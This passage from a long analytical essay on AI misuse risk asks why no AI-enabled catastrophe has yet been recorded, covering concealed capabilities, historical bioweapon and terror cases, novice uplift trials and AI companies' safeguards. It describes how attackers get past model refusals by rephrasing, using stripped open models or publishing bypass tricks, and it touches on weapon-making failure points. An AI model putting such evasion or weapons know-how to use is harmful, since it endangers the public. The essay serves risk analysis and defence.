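That suggests a persistence of about 0.94. If stealth is again half of persistence and the stakes double as before, the best threshold rises from a 4 to a 5, and the owner attacks in only one year out of three. Someone who knew nothing about the stakes should expect a fully armed owner to go four years without attacking about 20 percent of the time.

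Ablon cautions that the RAND results apply only to similar collections of flaws. Böck argues that the sample is probably biased, since a company whose data pointed the other way could have declined to share them. The study also counts a flaw as rediscovered only if somebody made it public, so it misses flaws that two spy agencies found and kept secret. That omission matters less here, because both agencies can still use such a flaw.

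The age of the data is a bigger problem, because AI now helps many more people search for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching would reduce persistence and lead owners to use their resources sooner. If outsiders found half of all secret flaws each year, persistence would be 0.5 and the best threshold would fall to a 3. The chance of four quiet years would drop from 20 percent to about 1 percent. So the better defenders become at finding flaws with AI, the less likely it is that attackers are holding a large stock of them during a long quiet period.

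The model also implies that attackers have little reason to save AI itself. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight AI model still has it after the attack, so the AI's stealth is about equal to its persistence. When the two are equal, the best policy is to act at every opportunity. But an attacker can use up the flaw, stolen password or network foothold that AI helped to obtain.

### Who can afford to wait

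Waiting makes sense mainly for governments. According to Axelrod and Iliev, the stakes stay roughly constant for a criminal who sells stolen card details, and perhaps also for a terrorist organisation bent on causing harm. Such attackers gain nothing by waiting and should strike as soon and for as long as they can. Waiting is also expensive. A later RAND study estimated that one programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons in working order.

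Treating an attacker's stakes as constant is only an approximation, though. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, then largely held back for nine months even though it had the means to kill on a large scale. It attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995 because its leaders expected a police raid.

Governments are sometimes less patient than is optimal in the model. In 2010 China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials that electronics makers need. It cut off supplies after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released the captain within three days, and Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved this power for a more important dispute. If governments sometimes waste a valuable resource on a minor quarrel, the fact that they haven't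 used one is somewhat better evidence that they don't have one.

### Two hidden arsenals

Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers, is the clearest recent example of attackers who appear to be saving a capability for later. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Its targets included communications, energy, transport and water companies. In Littleton, Massachusetts, the hackers spent more than 300 days in the network of the electricity and water utility.

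Many of these targets had little worth spying on. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war with the United States, which China denies. The group avoided notice by using stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers. Nobody has publicly shown that AI helped, and much of the activity predates ChatGPT.

In this case, the hackers hid their intrusion and have not used their capability for sabotage. This fits the model well, because sabotage would reveal their access and lead the victims to close it, and it would be far more valuable during a war over Taiwan. Anyone who judged the danger to American utilities in 2022 by counting acts of Chinese sabotage would have found none, even though the hackers already had access.

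The Soviet Union hid something much larger, a new programme to make biological weapons with genetic engineering. It was starting the programme at about the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons, in April 1972. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. Yet Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that, until an accident in 1979, Western intelligence analysts had missed every clue that the Soviet Union was producing material for these weapons.

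Former scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that they thought the weapons were for use in a major war, and many named China as the target. Zilinskas adds that an argument for the programme could have been its ability to start an epidemic among Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange. None of the scientists had clearance to see the plans, so these are informed guesses. If they are right, decades without a Soviet biological attack were evidence only that no such war had begun.

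### The anthrax of Sverdlovsk

The 1979 accident shows how far a government can hide an event that has already killed people. On 2 April, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 66 people died, which is above the threshold of 50. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

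The secret began to come out after six months, when a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported rumours of a germ accident. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, which nobody had understood when the intelligence first came in.

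Even then, experts disagreed. The Carter-era State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that most of an American intelligence committee thought the Soviet Union very probably still had an active weapons programme at the site, while the State Department considered the evidence inadequate. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992, 13 years after it happened.

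Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk with a team and found that he had been wrong. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from family interviews, names on gravestones and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. Of the 66 patients the team could place on a map, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in six villages. The wind blew in that direction on 2 April but rarely again that month.

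The deaths became known abroad within a year, but their cause remained in dispute for 13 years. Sverdlovsk was an accident, but a government could use the same methods to conceal an attack on its own territory. Concealment would be much harder abroad, where the government doesn't control the hospitals or the press.

### Salad bars in Oregon

A small group can hide a biological attack too, at least for a while. In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated the salad bars. They hoped to win a county election by making other residents too sick to vote, and they needed to avoid suspicion for the plan to work.

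Health officials at first attributed the outbreak to food handlers. Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997) later rejected that explanation because there was no evidence that sick employees had started the outbreak, and poor refrigeration, though it may have helped the bacteria grow, could not have introduced them. The attack was discovered about a year after it happened, when the guru publicly accused former aides and a criminal investigation began. Investigators found a matching strain in a laboratory at the commune. Nobody had died, but 45 people had been hospitalized, so an attack that caused close to 50 serious injuries had at first gone unrecognized.

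The origins of some outbreaks remain uncertain decades later. Anthrax infected more than 10,000 people during the last years of the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and researchers still argue about whether government forces spread it. *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic*, a review of the question, points out that about 95 percent of the cases seen by doctors were uncomplicated skin infections, unlike the deadly inhaled anthrax of Sverdlovsk. This is one reason to think the epidemic was natural.

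Failed attacks are the easiest to miss. When Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities did not learn the cause until years later. Doctors have no cases to report when an attack makes nobody ill, so any list of precursors to a biological catastrophe is likely to be incomplete.

### Why investigators may never learn that AI was used

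An attacker can hide AI's contribution much more easily than the attack itself. The remains of a bomb show which chemicals the bomber used, but not whether the recipe came from a chatbot, a manual or a friend. Code written with AI can look like code that a competent programmer wrote alone, and an attacker can edit it. The best evidence is usually the conversation with the AI, which may exist only on the attacker's device or an AI company's servers. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer and then destroyed the computer, no company has a copy.

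Even when the evidence survives, investigators may have no reason to look for it. A prosecutor with a confession and a murder weapon can win without knowing who or what advised the killer. After a breach, a company wants to restore its systems and limit its legal liability, and it seldom publishes a full account.

The discovery of the known cases depended on luck or on who was watching. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers used its model. Researchers found ARTEX installations through exposed control pages, and Boko Haram's use of chatbots became known in detail only through Juelich's interviews. An attacker who used a private model and told nobody would have escaped all three kinds of discovery.

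As in the Boko Haram case, even a recovered conversation does not show whether the attack would have failed without AI. Investigators may also credit AI for advice that made no difference.

We can partly get around the problem by counting all large attacks, whatever tools the attackers used. If hidden use of AI were causing many catastrophes, the total would rise even if nobody knew why. But this test works poorly for common kinds of attack. In the database that Clauset and Woodard used, attacks that killed more than 50 people averaged about 2.5 a year, or ten in four years. If hidden use of AI added one more each year, we would expect 14 in four years. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in seven, so nobody could confidently detect the addition.

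The test works well for biological terrorism, because the Maryland database recorded no biological attack that killed more than 50 people in 35 years. A single one would stand out at once, and nobody could still call the record quiet. Investigators would certainly look for the cause, although they might never learn whether AI had helped.

### What attackers cannot hide

Most terrorists want an audience. They attack to frighten the public, attract recruits or force a government to respond, and a secret attack does none of these things. Many groups don't claim their attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo denied responsibility for the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, but in these cases the public could still see that an attack had happened.

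Extortionists also have to reveal the attack, at least to the victim, to demand a ransom. A small company may pay quietly, but a victim that loses a billion dollars usually can't, because customers notice that its services have stopped and investors want to know where the money went. Large thefts are hard to hide for the same reason. When North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the company announced the loss the same day.

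Spies are the exception, because their victims may never learn of the theft. If a government uses AI to copy the designs of a new aircraft or medicine, the owner still has the designs, and the loss could exceed a billion dollars over the following decade without appearing in any count of attacks. Concealment is therefore a good explanation for the lack of known espionage catastrophes and for the lack of sabotage by governments waiting for a war.

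Secrecy is a poor explanation for the absence of mass-casualty terrorism or of ransomware attacks that shut down whole industries. It does not explain the absence of an AI-enabled pandemic unless a known outbreak had a hidden origin. The disturbed loners Amodei worries about have little reason to hold a working weapon in reserve, so something else must explain why they have not attacked.

### "They are hiding it"

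Concealment, like a long lag, can explain away any record unless the person citing it specifies who is hiding, what they are hiding and what traces they should leave.

Volt Typhoon left unexplained log-ins on networks that contained little worth stealing. Evidence of the Soviet programme came from émigrés' stories, satellite photographs of trucks and, eventually, defectors. A hidden biological attack may leave patients with an unusual form of a disease. Natural anthrax is almost always a skin infection, so cases of inhaled anthrax should make doctors suspicious, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains. A secret project to make a pathogen with AI would probably leave records of equipment and DNA orders and of conversations with an AI system, and perhaps an infected worker.

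These traces can take years to surface, and their absence is evidence only if somebody could have found them. Still, a secret becomes less plausible as more people have to keep it. Suppose that a hidden programme has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year. It then has a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of staying secret for four years, so one undiscovered programme is plausible. But if there were ten such programmes with independent chances of exposure, the chance that all ten stayed secret for four years would be only 1.5 percent.

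Several years without public evidence therefore do little to weaken the claim that one government has a hidden capability. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that dozens of groups have secretly built AI-assisted weapons, because by now at least one of those groups should have had an accident, a defector or an arrest.

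## Other explanations for the quiet: few attackers, hard work, working safeguards

There may be very few people with the most alarming motives, the work may be too hard for them, or safeguards may be stopping them. Any of these could explain why such people have not attacked, which delay and secrecy do not. All three would result in the same absence of catastrophes, but they have different implications for the next few years.

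A simple model separates them:

attacks per year = motivated people × share able to succeed × share not stopped

Motivated people are those who begin a serious attempt in a given year. They are able to succeed if the attempt would work without interference, such as a chatbot's refusal, a closed account, a rejected DNA order or an arrest.

In each of the three imaginary worlds below, a catastrophic biological attack happens once every 200 years. The second-to-last column gives the yearly rate if AI made attackers ten times as likely to succeed (capped at 100 percent), and the last column gives the yearly rate if nobody stopped any attackers.

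| Reason for the quiet | Motivated people a year | Share able | Share not stopped | Attacks a year | With tenfold ability | With no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers | 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hard work | 50 | 0.02% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Working safeguards | 50 | 50% | 0.02% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 25 |

Each of the three worlds has a 98 percent chance of getting through four years without an attack, so we can't tell from the record which one we live in. A tenfold gain in ability matters most where the work is hard. There it raises the rate from one attack in 200 years to one in 20, and the rate could still rise much further because only 0.2 percent of attackers would then be able to succeed. In the other two worlds, half of the motivated people could already succeed, so better AI can at most double the rate. Where attackers are so few that someone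 tries only once in 50 years, attacks can't happen more often than that, even with perfect AI and no safeguards. Where safeguards are what prevents attacks, better AI makes little difference, but losing the safeguards would mean 25 attacks a year.

These factors affect one another. People who would never have attempted a hard weapon may attempt an easier one. But a novice who depends on a chatbot leaves a record of conversations that the company running it can read.

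Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a more detailed version in which ability depends on time:

yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time *t*. AI raises p(t), and safeguards lower it because attackers spend part of their time getting around them. Suppose a project takes a novice 12 months alone or two months with AI, and the novice will give up after three. With AI, the novice can finish in time. If evading the safeguards adds two months, the project takes four, and the novice gives up even though the safeguards could be beaten.

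### Few attackers

The best evidence that few people want to make a biological weapon is that thousands of biologists earn doctorates every year and almost none of them attack anyone. This evidence is weaker if few of them could make such a weapon.

Two practitioners whom Abi Olvera consulted for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* give answers that differ about a hundredfold. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities could misuse a viral genome, and that including the private sector could raise the total by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague starts with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and industry scientists. He then assumes that one in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for the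 hundreds of days required. At the lower end, that gives

400,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 40 people

and at the upper end, 70. AI could supply the missing knowledge. If it did so for everyone, the total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, but no further, because a chatbot can't provide equipment or an empty laboratory.

The two estimates support very different conclusions about motivation. Suppose that for 20 years nobody in the capable group has attacked with a virus made in a laboratory. If the group has 10,000 members, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 attacks a year per million capable people. If it has 50 members, the bound is 3,000 per million, which is too high to be reassuring. Even the smaller bound would allow up to 15 more attacks a year if AI made another million people capable. The true rate is probably much lower. Righetti's model, for example, uses a rate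 of 0.3 attempts a year per million capable people.

Scientists' behavior may also be a poor guide to how other people would act, because earning a doctorate takes years of patience and gives them a career to lose. Not all scientists are harmless, though. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters of 2001.

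Ivins killed five people. In a 2026 article for CTC at West Point, a counterterrorism research centre, Peter Bergen compares him with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub with semi-automatic weapons. Someone who wants to kill many people quickly has little reason to learn microbiology.

Terrorists with political aims have further reasons to avoid biological weapons. Olvera points out that an attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and that vaccinating one's own side would give the plan away. She adds that AI makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier too. If it helps with every weapon, it may not change which one an attacker prefers. If so, the first AI-enabled catastrophe would probably involve a familiar weapon, as have the AI-assisted attacks that researchers have documented so far.

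However, attackers prefer simple weapons partly because complicated ones are difficult, and that preference could weaken if AI reduced the difficulty. That would fit Klempner's view that capability is scarcer than motivation. The number of motivated people is also unlikely to be close to zero, if Righetti's specialists are right about how many Americans intend to use ricin. But most of those people may want to poison one person rather than thousands, in which case very few would want to cause a catastrophe.

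### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that had the motive and still failed. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the CTC at West Point, and it recruited scientists from Japan's best students. In 1990, its members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from vehicles around Tokyo, three years before they released the harmless anthrax. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the 1990 spraying.

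The cult made sarin but used it badly. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that it had not worked out where and how to release the sarin in the subway. The cult had planned to spray the liquid as a fine mist, which could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Instead, its members punctured plastic bags of sarin with umbrella tips and let it leak onto the train floors.

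These failures came from Aum's lack of ability, not from safeguards. Its members were motivated, and almost nobody stopped them. The police did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack, when the cult had been trying to make such weapons for about five years.

AI might have corrected some of Aum's mistakes. The group chose a harmless strain and a poor method of release, which were errors of knowledge and planning that a good adviser could have caught. Advice would have helped less with production, where a laboratory has to repeat a delicate process reliably. Aum's record is therefore good evidence that the work was hard for well-funded scientists in the 1990s, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a similar group with the models of 2026.

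### What trials with novices show

The Active Site trial is the most direct measurement of how much AI helps with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

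Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The models ran without their safety filters, so filter refusals cannot explain the result.

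Four participants with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants with AI considered it less useful at the end than in the second week.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Results on the smaller steps suggest some benefit, since people with AI did better at 21 of the 22 that the team tracked. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days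 sooner. After pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

A tenfold gain is well outside that range, so the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about why they didn't. Many readers concluded that hands-on skill is the barrier, because it comes only with practice. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) offered another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI.

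In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them made the correct DNA, which suggested a laboratory success rate of 21 percent. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their final attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked, so the laboratory success rate may have been as high as 41 percent. That is an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might also have been clumsier. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice rather than a lack of laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

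### Newer models

Results from newer models deserve more weight, but most come from work done on a computer. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they used AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The 2025 participants often lacked accurate guidance, but nobody has shown in a public trial that novices can follow it to the end.

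The review also cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as others on biological tasks done entirely on a computer, a far larger benefit than Active Site found in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the models in the study included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both of which Active Site's participants could use. The difference therefore comes mainly from the kind of work rather than the age of the models.

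Models also still struggle to decide what to do after an experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria, which came from what the laboratories had decided. A one-sentence hint that a novice wouldn't know to give improved their answers, so the agents often had the knowledge but did not see that it applied.

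Automated laboratories could remove some of the need for hands-on laboratory skill. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already designed and run 36,000 experiments on equipment at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). The experts NTI consulted said, however, that such laboratories could automate particular procedures but could not switch flexibly between the many that a project needs.

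No public laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese one. The result was not statistically significant, and because the trial compared the two models only with each other, it could not show how much either helps beyond a search engine. Reflection's own laboratory trials were at an early stage. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. When a trial takes that long, attackers can use a better model by the time the results are known.

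Computer security shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people attack exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. Hardly anyone completed the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, but most of the estimated benefits were not statistically significant. By September 2026, attackers with newer models and the ARTEX framework were breaking into organisations around the world. The trial's results may have been accurate for the models tested but a poor guide to the next year.

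### Working safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their protections in mid-2025. Clymer and colleagues expect such companies to go beyond refusals and filters: to suspend and then ban users who keep asking suspicious questions, verify identities so that they can't easily return, and pay people who report ways around the protections.

These measures slow people down even when they do not stop them. Aguirre and colleagues report that in the computer security trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. That is a minor nuisance for a patient attacker but may discourage an impulsive one.

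Outside the AI companies, many DNA manufacturers voluntarily screen orders, though Transformer reported in February 2026 that no American law or rule required it. An executive order by President Biden would have required federally funded researchers to buy from firms that screen, but President Trump rescinded it, and the deadline for a replacement passed without one. Police work is a more visible safeguard. In 2025, for example, Indian authorities arrested a doctor with links to Islamic State who was carrying material suitable for making ricin.

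It is hard to tell how much of the quiet these safeguards explain. Before May 2025, AI companies' protections were weaker, and no catastrophe happened then either. But the models were also weaker, so there was less to protect against. Since then, capable models and strong protections have arrived together, so we can't separate their effects from the record alone.

The quiet might also continue for a while after safeguards failed. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody published a trick that defeated all of a model's protections. With their example settings, the estimated risk took three months to pass the danger threshold, because attackers needed time to finish their projects. Someone who concluded after two quiet months that the safeguards had been unnecessary would have been wrong.

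### The year-2000 bug

Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 attacks a year, but only for a world with the safeguards in place. If the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, the bound for a world without them is 7.5 a year, and if they stop 99 in 100, it is 75. The clean record cannot show which of these figures is right, so it cannot show that the safeguards are unnecessary. Nor does it show that they are necessary, since there would also be no catastrophes if the safeguards were useless and nobody attacked.

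People had the same argument about the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and repairing them. When 2000 arrived, little went wrong. The bug disrupted data from American spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect results about the risk of Down's syndrome, but planes flew and the power stayed on. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, while the engineers who had done the repairs said their work had prevented a disaster.

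Neither side could prove its case from the computers that had been repaired for Y2K, so the better argument came from those that had not. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States or Australia and had suffered little. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries depended less on old custom-made software and had benefited from corrections that suppliers made for customers everywhere. The comparison suggests that the most expensive precautions probably achieved little, but it does not show that banks could safely have left their old systems alone.

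### Models without enforceable safeguards

Open-weight models offer a similar comparison for AI, which gives sceptics a good reply. No company can read the conversations or close the account of someone who runs such a model privately, so if only the safeguards of leading companies prevented catastrophes, people should have caused some with open-weight models. Rohit Krishnan made this point about Chinese models in 2025, and it still holds.

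The strength of the reply depends on when open-weight models became good enough to matter. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about a year. In late 2025, it estimated that the average gap was about three months. The table applies both gaps to the two biological milestones discussed earlier and assumes, as before, that attackers need two years on average to exploit a new capability.

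| Milestone for closed models | Open-weight models catch up | Effective exposure by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, o3 matches expert virologists on a test | July 2025 to April 2026 | 5 months to 1 month |
| December 2025, OpenAI's warning about GPT-5.2 | March 2026 to December 2026 | 1.5 months to none |

For pathogens, then, we can learn little so far from comparing open-weight and closed models, because both kinds were harmless in this respect in 2023 and 2024. The capability gap between them may also be wider or narrower in biology than on general tests.

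The reply is stronger for computer crime, where the lag is closer to one month. Most attackers who use ARTEX run it with cheap Chinese models, and this has led to a wave of intrusions but no known catastrophe. This suggests that something other than leading companies' safeguards has limited the damage per attack. The wave also shows that weakly guarded models lead to trouble once they are good enough and someone has built the software to exploit them.

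In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a test of how much 27 AI models would help with requests based on real terrorist cases. According to DW, 32 percent of more than 2,300 requests produced usable information. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. In a larger test of more than 130 models that autumn, three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The standard was strict, since a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

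These tests measure whether a model answers, not whether an attacker could carry out the advice. But if about a third of requests succeed on the first try, refusals alone are unlikely to explain the absence of catastrophes, because a determined person can rephrase the question or try another model. A shortage of attackers and the difficulty of carrying out an attack are more plausible as the main explanations. The July test used single messages, so it shows little about protections that work over time, such as account bans.

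### What each explanation predicts as AI improves

If attackers are scarce, catastrophic attacks will stay rare however good the models become. Police will still find hardly anyone trying to make a pathogen, even as novices start to succeed in laboratory trials and open-weight models catch up. The danger would then come from a change in people rather than in technology, such as the emergence of another cult like Aum Shinrikyo.

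If the difficulty of the work is what prevents catastrophes, each improvement in AI advice and automation will bring more attackers within reach of success. Successful attacks may appear suddenly, because a project with many steps fails until every step is possible. Before that, failed attempts should get further than they used to. A plotter who once would have given up after reading a few papers might be caught with living cells and a half-finished virus. Trials with newer models should also show novices with AI outperforming those without it by a growing margin, in laboratory work as well as on computer tasks.

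If safeguards are responsible, AI companies should be blocking serious attempts now, and their records should show more of them each year. The public record could stay clean for a long time and then worsen within months of an open-weight model becoming capable enough or someone finding a reliable way around the safeguards. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, considers this possibility by examining how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

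## When a clean record is informative

Delay, secrecy, scarce attackers, hard work and safeguards can each explain an absence of catastrophes, so it might seem that such an absence could never justify much confidence. Sometimes it does. Airline passengers rely on a long record of safe flights every time they board. A quiet period is strong evidence of low risk if it would have been very unlikely under a high risk, and it is a good guide to the future if the future will be similar. Together, these require five conditions:

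1. There have been many real trials, and they resemble the feared event closely enough to count.
2. Effects are prompt, so a trial that was going to end in disaster would already have done so.
3. Effects are visible, so somebody would have noticed a disaster and recognised its cause.
4. Conditions are stable, so future trials will resemble past ones.
5. Nothing else has produced the silence, such as protection that might lapse or a catastrophe so complete that nobody would be left to record it.

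Most of these conditions affect one number, which is how many catastrophes the record should contain if the worried view is right:

expected catastrophes on record = N × p × f × v × u

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts, and *p* is the chance, on the worried view, that an attempt would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The variable *f* is the share of attempts that have had time to finish, *v* is the share of catastrophes that people would recognise, and *u* is the share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop.

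If the worried view is right and 1,000 attempts each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 22,000. Now suppose that only 30 percent of the attempts have had time to finish, that people would recognise 80 percent of catastrophes, and that safeguards stop three attempts in four. The expected number falls to 0.6, and the chance of an empty record rises to 55 percent. None of these three assumptions is extreme, but together they turn the empty record from nearly conclusive evidence against the worried view into weak evidence.

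The formula omits stability because stability concerns the future, and a record can prove that a danger was small last year without proving anything about next year.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle physics has the best example of an informative record. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up, critics worried that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert whatever they touched into more strangelets. Switching the machine on to find out was not an acceptable test, so *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a study for the laboratory that built it, looked at collisions that happen in nature.

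Cosmic rays are particles from space that strike the atmosphere, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. More than 3 × 10²² of them with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their lifetimes, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has survived about a billion, and the stars of the visible universe about 10³¹.

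This record easily meets most of the conditions. The trials are countless, the destruction of a star would be conspicuous, the laws of physics have not changed, and no safeguards protected the stars. But the natural trials may not be comparable to collisions in the LHC. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. In the LHC two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, but a neutral one created by a cosmic ray might pass through.

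Physicists therefore needed denser targets, and Ellis and colleagues turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the legal fight over the LHC, describes how hard it was to find suitable ones. The physicists Giddings and Mangano found that neutron stars could not settle the question because their strong magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than those in the LHC. Many white dwarfs have the same problem or are not dense enough, but Giddings and Mangano identified eight with the right mass, magnetic field and age. For this one scenario, the relevant record was therefore eight stars rather than 10³¹ experiments, though each star had survived a very long bombardment.

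AI misuse has only a partial equivalent, the record of natural viruses. Viruses have been mutating and infecting people throughout human history without wiping us out, which is some evidence about how dangerous a new natural virus is likely to be. But an attacker could combine traits that rarely evolve together, or release a pathogen in several cities at once. Natural outbreaks also don't show whether anyone will attempt an attack.

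### A bound can be small and still too large

Even when the trials are comparable, a clean record gives only an upper bound on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the safety case for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One group of physicists had argued from the observed rate of exploding stars that the chance of a strangelet destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. Kent points out that this is the largest risk the observations allow, not an estimate of the risk. The true figure could be zero, as accepted theory implied. But anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to accept a risk that high. With six billion people alive at the time, it allows

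2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

Kent thinks it clear that the experiment would not have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

Such figures are easy to misinterpret. The same group wrote that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. At up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run, the risks add up to as much as one, so the result was compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth during that time.

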